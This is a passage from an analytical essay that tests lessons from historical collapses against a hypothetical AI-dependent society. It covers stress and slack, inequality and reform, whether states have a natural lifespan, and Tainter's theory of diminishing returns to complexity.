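Estimates of how long recovery would take rely heavily on past collapses. For example, Jehn's estimate of 2,500 years to rebuild a complex society comes from pre-industrial records, so it is useful only if survivors would be in much the same position as the people in those records. The same doubt applies to lessons from Rome, the Maya or the Bronze Age.

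Bartha's conditions for a good analogy suggest testing each lesson by identifying the mechanism behind it and the conditions that mechanism needs, then checking whether those conditions would hold in an AI-dependent world. Returning to village farming, for example, required land, tools, seed and someone who knew how to farm. Many families in rural Ethiopia still have all of these, but hardly anyone in London does.

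A lesson that fails the test may still be true. Londoners might come through a breakdown well because the lorries kept running, but the history of villages is no reason to expect it. Passing the test also doesn't make a lesson reliable if its mechanism was doubtful to begin with, and historians still argue about what caused most collapses.

### How much of the past counts

The longest record we have is the survival of the species. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to limit the yearly chance that a natural event will wipe it out. If that chance is μ, then:

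chance of surviving *T* years = (1 − μ)ᵀ

If the annual risk of extinction had been one in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues all but rule out a risk that high. A risk of one in 87,000 would have given humanity about a 10 per cent chance, so they call the true risk "likely" to be lower. These limits don't apply to dangers that our ancestors never faced.

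Seth Baum argued in 2023 that this 200,000-year record of survival is a poor guide even to natural dangers. The harm from an asteroid or a solar storm depends partly on people's exposure and vulnerability, which have both changed greatly. A solar storm can cut off electricity, which hunter-gatherers did not need. For nearly all of those years, people lived in small bands that found their own food, so their survival shows little about how billions of people with global supply chains would fare. The change could also make us safer, since an industrial society can store food for a disaster or perhaps deflect an asteroid. Even where the record suggests that the species would survive, it does not show that a civilization would, since humanity also survived the fall of Rome and the Maya cities.

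Florian Jehn accepts Baum's point about hunter-gatherers but thinks complex societies of the last 2,000 years or so are similar enough to ours to learn from. He relies on Seshat, a databank in which Peter Turchin and colleagues record what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. In 2018, they scored societies in 30 regions on nine measures of complexity, such as territory size and the use of writing and money. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measures that captures the most variation between societies.

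One combination captured 76 per cent of the variation. A society with a large territory usually also had a populous capital, officials and writing, so a single number can describe roughly how complex it was. In most regions, that number rose for one or two thousand years and then levelled off. Upper Egypt reached its plateau about 5,000 years ago and most of the others about 2,000 years ago, which is where Jehn gets his cut-off.

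The data stop at industrialisation, however. Jehn could not find a study that compared complexity before and after it, so he assumes that modern societies are about as complex on this scale as the most complex earlier ones, which he admits is a big assumption. Even a perfect comparison would not show how much food a society has in reserve. Two cities could have the same score while one kept a year's grain in its stores and the other had three days' food in its shops. The scores are therefore better evidence about how people organise themselves than about whether they would have enough to eat. Jehn has most confidence in lessons about human behaviour, such as how hard it is to get large groups to cooperate.

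Historians object instead that outsiders misunderstand the collapses they draw lessons from. Haldon, Chase and colleagues, in *Demystifying Collapse* (2020), say that writers squeeze generations of experience into a few lines and treat one scholar's hypothesis as settled fact. They point to the Ottoman and Spanish empires, which weakened over two or three centuries, partly because of a colder climate. Good records show the many causes at work, so nobody says that the cold made these empires collapse. Writers often make such claims about ancient kingdoms, whose records are much thinner.

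Haldon and colleagues would reserve the word "collapse" for cases that meet four conditions. The society loses the institutions and relationships that defined it. This happens within years or decades. The loss is irreversible and outlasts the society's normal ups and downs. The society also loses much of what it had built up, such as its population, trade and knowledge. A power cut that ends after a day clearly fails the third condition. They call slower and more uneven changes "transformations", and count the end of the Western Roman Empire among them. They argue that most people there carried on largely as before, and that the despairing accounts come from a tiny elite.

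This calm picture is hard to reconcile with the abandoned farms Devereaux describes, though both accounts may be partly right if the countryside emptied slowly.

Scholars have also studied failures much more than successes. Grist's *Climate Change Has Toppled Some Civilizations But Not Others* cites a 2021 review of research on climate and past societies, in which 77 per cent of the studies emphasised catastrophe and 10 per cent emphasised resilience. Someone who read only about catastrophes would overestimate how often drought destroys a society and would not learn what the survivors did differently. More reliable lessons come from comparing societies that failed with similar ones that survived.

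| Lesson | What it depends on | In an AI-dependent world |
|---|---|---|
| Several stresses combine | Different troubles use up the same reserves | Holds, but a single shared fault could be enough |
| Lost slack makes small shocks dangerous | Reserves cost money in good years | Holds |
| Inequality and lost legitimacy weaken the response | The response needs many people's cooperation | Holds for a long breakdown, less for a short outage |
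| Reform can avert collapse | Leaders have time and a reason to change course | Possible, but some of the old reasons are weaker |
| Decline leaves time to adapt | The change is slow and people notice it | Fails for sudden outages |
| Ordinary people gain | They can feed themselves without the state | Fails for most city people |
| Neighbours restore order | A working society is close enough to help | Fails if the damage is worldwide and even |
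| States have a natural lifespan | Many similar states grow fragile with age | Does not apply to a technical system |
| Complexity brings diminishing returns | Each extra layer costs more and achieves less | Contested |

### Stress and slack

A shock that destroys one society may not destroy another. Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, collected more than 150 past crises and found no environmental stress that reliably brought societies down. China's Ming dynasty fell amid famine, epidemics and severe cold. But the Tang dynasty and Russia's Romanovs fell without any major environmental trouble, while the Byzantine and Ottoman empires survived decades of famine and plague. According to Grist, Chinese dynasties also survived some of the largest volcanic eruptions of the last 500 years, including Tambora in 1815. In Washington State University's *Aging societies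 more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the archaeologist Tim Kohler says droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers", whose effect depends on what is already happening inside a society.

Stresses combine partly because a society draws on the same reserves of money, food, staff and public patience to deal with all of them. Suppose a country has reserves of 100 units and can rebuild 10 a year. A crisis that uses 60 leaves it with 40. It could get through a second crisis of the same size two years later, when its reserves are back to 60, but not one year later, when they are at 50. A historian who looked only at the second crisis might not see why such an ordinary event brought the country down.

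An AI-dependent world would have the same problem. Engineers repairing a damaged data centre cannot look for a fault in a model at the same time, and the customers of two failed suppliers may need the same spare machines. Microsoft's outage was worse because an unrelated problem had already used some of its spare capacity.

However, the historical pattern could also make people overconfident about rich, peaceful and well-governed countries. A software failure can disrupt them even when they have no other troubles for it to combine with. The CrowdStrike update crashed computers in places with no drought, war or debt crisis because those computers all ran the same software.

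The best evidence about slack comes from the Qing, China's last dynasty, which took power in 1644. Hoyer and colleagues describe how state granaries helped the country through serious droughts and famines in the first half of Qing rule without much unrest. By the nineteenth century, neglect and corruption had weakened the granaries. Droughts and floods were similar to earlier ones, but the unrest was much worse and included the Taiping rebellion of 1850 to 1864, one of the deadliest civil wars in history.

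Comparing a state with its own past makes it easier to isolate what changed, but here more than the granaries had changed. The population had grown far faster than the farmland, and Britain and other foreign powers were pressuring the government. The comparison shows that losing the granaries made things worse, but not by how much.

The Ottoman Empire kept up its reserves for longer. In the 1590s it had its worst drought on record, along with rebellions and foreign wars. Hoyer and colleagues credit the state's survival partly to irrigation works, drinking-water systems and arrangements for feeding people in need. Even so, parts of the empire lost half their people or more between the 1580s and 1630s.

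Gaelic Ireland shows why people may never build up slack. Severe winters repeatedly killed large numbers of cattle, but the Irish, unlike farmers in Britain, did not store winter fodder. Haldon and colleagues suggest that this may have been a reasonable gamble. Most Irish winters were mild, and widespread cattle raiding made it useful to keep the herds moving. Bishops and kings responded to bad winters with prayers, penance and new laws, which may have helped keep order but did not supply fodder.

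A port that lays off its planners is making a similar gamble, so the mechanism carries over almost unchanged, with one difference that makes matters worse. An inspector can open a granary and see whether it is empty, but hospital managers would have to run a trial to find out whether their nurses could still work from paper records.

### Inequality and reform

Hoyer and colleagues use structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone developed and Turchin extended, to explain why some societies respond badly to shocks. Pressure builds when living standards fall, when too many ambitious people compete for too few high positions, and when the state runs short of money and authority. Hong Xiuquan, for example, led the Taiping rebellion after repeatedly failing the examinations for government office, and other frustrated candidates joined him. When a drought or war follows, people who think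 the government serves somebody else are less willing to pay, obey or share.

Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico, lasted for more than a thousand years in a dry region. In its early centuries, rich people's houses were not much larger than other people's, and everyone could use the temples and plazas. After about 800 CE, elite houses became larger relative to the rest, and images of individual rulers became more prominent. The population then fell. Drought is an unlikely explanation, because nearby settlements grew at the same time, including some in the driest parts of the valley. Hoyer and colleagues think many residents left to escape the growing inequality.

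In a comparison of 26 Mesoamerican settlements, those with more shared public space and infrastructure tended to flourish for longer. This is only a correlation, and a city that is doing well for other reasons can build more plazas.

Structural-demographic theory has had few independent tests. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research that applies mathematical methods to history, counts 35 works mainly about the theory. Sixteen apply it to particular cases, and only two set out to test it. In one of those two, Turchin and a colleague assess Turchin's own forecast of unrest around 2020. A theory that scholars mostly use to explain crises after they happen can seem better supported than it is, because most societies have some poor people, some rivals for office and some financial trouble.

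The narrower claim, that people cooperate less with a government they distrust, depends much less on this theory. Trust would matter greatly if an AI failure left cities short of food for weeks, because rationing works only if most people take no more than their share, and volunteers would have to load lorries by hand. New York's two blackouts suggest that the state of a city can matter more than the length of a power cut. But trust matters less in a short outage that a few engineers can end by restoring an older version of a program, because the public hardly needs to cooperate.

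Past societies occasionally relieved the pressure before it destroyed them. In a policy brief on 168 crises, Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) report that the vast majority ended in massive loss of life, failed institutions, civil war or complete collapse. A few societies came through with fairly mild consequences, and some were later more stable and prosperous than before.

England is one of the exceptions, where reform came in time. Between 1789 and 1870 France had a series of revolutions, while England had none, despite a similar climate and many angry workers. From 1838 to 1857 the Chartists, a mass movement of working people, campaigned for political rights. Part of the English elite supported reforms that improved wages and safety at work. *CRISES AVERTED* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) examines this case and others like it.

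The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, identifies two conditions that helped some past societies. Outside enemies gave rulers a reason to keep their people loyal and fit to fight. Rome and England could also send people abroad, which reduced competition for land and work at home.

Both conditions would be weaker in an AI-dependent world. The world as a whole has nowhere to send people. Governments still have rivals, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments have less reason to look after workers and soldiers if machines do more of the work and fighting. Rivalry may also push governments to adopt AI faster, which is the opposite of the reform they would need.

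On the other hand, the reforms would be smaller. An English landowner in 1840 might have had to share political power. A government that wanted ports to keep human planners, or hospitals to practise working without AI, would mainly have to pay for it. Companies could object to the cost, but the reforms would not take away anyone's title or estate.

History gives little reason to expect that a bad enough failure would bring about such reforms by itself. Across the 168 crises, *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and Bennett, 2025) found no correlation between how severe a crisis was and how much reform followed. It also found that crises had not become milder over time.

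### Comforting lessons that no longer apply

Of the reassuring lessons from past collapses, their slowness is the least reliable, because a power grid can fail in seconds. Some parts of a breakdown would still develop over decades, but a slow decline leaves time to adapt only if people notice it. Haldon and colleagues argue that most people cannot recognise a collapse while they are in it. By the time the Western Roman Empire had faded away, most of its former subjects had never known it at full strength, and they saw what remained as the old world under new rulers.

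The same could happen in a hospital. A doctor who starts work in 2045 would not miss a skill that her older colleagues lost in 2035, and she would think it normal that a hospital cannot run without AI. Even if the change took seventy years, its slowness would help little if nobody compared the end with the beginning.

The idea that ordinary people gain when a state falls has some support. In *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, Curry (2024) quotes a calculation that wealth inequality in the late Western Roman Empire was about three-quarters of the maximum possible, at which one person would own everything above subsistence. Hoyer and colleagues suggest that collapse can be an adaptation, since it may clear away a system that no longer works. However, the people who left Monte Albán could walk to another settlement and farm there, which few city people could do now.

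Trade, like help from outside, depends on having neighbours who escaped the damage. According to Grist, the environmental historian Dagomar Degroot lists trade networks among the ways societies have coped with a changing climate, because a region with a poor harvest can buy from one with a good harvest. That still works for a local drought, but to protect against an AI failure, a government would also need trading partners that use different AI suppliers.

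### Do states have a natural lifespan?

Some writers go further than these lessons and argue that states grow old and die at a fairly predictable age. The main evidence comes from Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, who borrowed survival analysis from biology and engineering. The method estimates a hazard rate, which is the chance that something will end at a given age if it has lasted that long:

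hazard at age *t* = states that end at age *t* ÷ states that reach age *t*

If 200 states reach the age of 100 and one of them ends that year, the hazard at 100 is 0.5 per cent. Older states are more fragile if the hazard rises with age, but if it stays flat, a 200-year-old state is as likely to end in a given year as a 10-year-old one.

We can't tell from an average lifespan whether states become more likely to collapse as they age. Suppose every state has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending each year, whatever its age. The average state then lasts about 200 years, but a state that has already lasted 200 years will still last about another 200 on average.

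Scheffer and colleagues used two datasets. The first, the Mortality of States dataset (MOROS), covers more than 440 states from 3100 BCE to 2021, of which they analysed 324 premodern ones. Co-author Luke Kemp had built it from surveys of empires, an encyclopedia, Seshat and other sources. The second contains 291 societies taken directly from Seshat. In both, the risk that a state would end in a given year rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then stayed roughly level.

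An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman found that the risk of an empire ending did not change with its age, based on 42 empires. Kemp gives more weight to the newer result because Arbesman's sample was small and stopped at 600 CE. Part of the rise in risk could still come from how historians keep records. A kingdom that fell apart after five years is less likely to appear in an encyclopedia than one that lasted fifty, so young states may look safer than they were. That could explain a low risk in the first few decades, but it is unlikely to explain an increase that continues for two centuries.

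A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as the end of a state. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), an entry can end with a full collapse or only a change of government, such as the Roman Republic becoming an empire or a coup replacing a Chinese dynasty. A stricter version counts only states that lost their independence for more than 25 years. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge warns users not to confuse the states in the dataset with societies or civilisations. Kemp also left out 30 cases because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. These include Minoan Crete and the Maya, whose collapse is one of the most famous.

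Many premodern states may have ended by conquest. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates farming states across the Old World, and only 30 per cent of them end through internal crisis. Growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest simulated empires all end through internal crisis, because few rivals are strong enough to invade them. These results come from a model, but they suggest that a premodern state's risk of ending at any given time depended partly on how dangerous its neighbours were.

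No neighbour could annex a worldwide network of AI services, so the risk of annexation that states faced has no equivalent. There would also be only one such network. Scheffer and colleagues could estimate a hazard for states because hundreds had already ended, but no AI-dependent world has ever existed, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its hazard.

It would be unclear how old an AI-dependent network was. A port might have cranes from 1995, scheduling software from 2021 and an AI model from last month. Its staff replace parts as they wear out, so its chance of failure depends more on maintenance than on when it was founded. Political collapse and the failure of services can also happen separately. Persian tax offices kept working after the Arab conquest, and Spain's government stayed in power through the 2025 blackout.

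Other organisations age differently from premodern states. *The mortality of companies* describes research in which firms' lifespans are close to what we would expect if their risk of dying did not change with age. *Cliophysics*, a study of African governments since independence, finds that in some countries a government's risk of ending is high at first, falls, and later rises again, while other countries show different patterns. An AI-dependent world would rely on companies, governments and machines together, so there is no good reason to assume that its risk of collapse would change with age as a premodern state's did.

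Scheffer, quoted by the University of Exeter, argues that modern societies are not immune to the mechanisms that weakened past ones. He and his colleagues suggest that these include environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, and institutions that enrich a few at everyone else's expense. These could well matter today, but each would have to pass the test separately. The 200-year figure does not show which of them caused the ageing.

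Complex systems often recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a large change. Scientists call this critical slowing down, and engineers may find it useful. Curry discusses it in the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States, which had crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. The gaps between crises averaged about two centuries but ranged from 140 to 255 years, so slower recovery would have been a better warning than the date.

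Cloud companies could record how long they take to recover from ordinary faults of similar size. If recovery times kept growing, the companies might be running out of spare capacity or skilled staff. This measure would not reveal a hidden flaw in a widely used program, because recovery times could stay normal until the flaw took effect.

### Diminishing returns to complexity

Tainter's explanation of collapse is the most ambitious of the mechanisms on offer. He argues that societies solve problems by adding complexity, in the form of more officials, specialists, soldiers and rules. They use the cheapest solutions first, so each further addition tends to cost more and achieve less. In economic terms, the marginal return falls:

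marginal return = extra benefit ÷ extra cost

Suppose a kingdom's first 1,000 soldiers save 5,000 bags of grain a year from raiders, and the next 1,000 save only 800. If every 1,000 soldiers eat 1,000 bags a year, the first group saves 5 bags for each bag it eats, and the second saves 0.8. The army as a whole still saves more than it eats, but the kingdom would be better off without the second group. Tainter argues that once enough of a society's spending returns less than it uses up, the society has little left for emergencies, and some of its people begin to see collapse as less of a burden than supporting the system.

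Rome is his main example. Early conquests paid so well that in 167 BCE, after seizing the treasury of Macedonia, the Romans stopped taxing themselves. Later the empire had few rich neighbours left to conquer but still had to pay for long frontiers. Emperors stretched their money by putting less silver in the coins, until by about 270 CE the coins contained hardly any. After that they raised taxes and recruited more soldiers and officials, and some peasants gave up their land because they could not pay the taxes.

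The pattern fits Rome well, but it is hard to test. Nobody can measure all the benefits that an extra official brought to a Roman province, and a historian who infers falling returns from the collapse itself is arguing in a circle. The eastern half of the empire is also a problem for the theory, because it had much the same army, taxes and bureaucracy but lasted nearly a thousand years longer. Tainter answers that the East was richer and could bear the cost. In later work, he adds that after losing much of their territory in the seventh century, the Byzantines cut their costs, partly by settling soldiers on the land. This makes the theory more convincing as history but less gloomy, because it means a society can simplify without collapsing.

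Turchin's Seshat data raise another doubt about Tainter's theory. Regions mostly stayed highly complex once they had become so, which seems odd if each increase in complexity brings less benefit than the last. Tainter could reply that individual states still fell and that their successors rebuilt the same complexity. The data cover regions over many centuries, so they cannot show how much any one state benefited from added complexity.

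Falling returns also do not mean that a society should stop investing. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Each researcher achieved far less, but the better chips were still worth much more than the researchers' salaries.

AI could raise or lower the returns on complexity. If it does the work of clerks, planners and inspectors for less money, a society can sustain more complexity. Tainter acknowledges that a new technology or source of energy can raise returns for a time. But managing the new problems AI creates also takes people and machines, as did the extra security that slowed OpenAI's research. Nobody knows which effect will be larger. Companies' reports of time saved don't settle the question, because they usually leave out the cost of backup systems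 and the effects of failures on other people.

Even if returns on complexity do fall, the rest of Tainter's argument may not apply to an AI-dependent society. A Roman farmer who stopped paying for the army still had his fields, but a hospital that gave up its AI might no longer have staff who knew the older methods.
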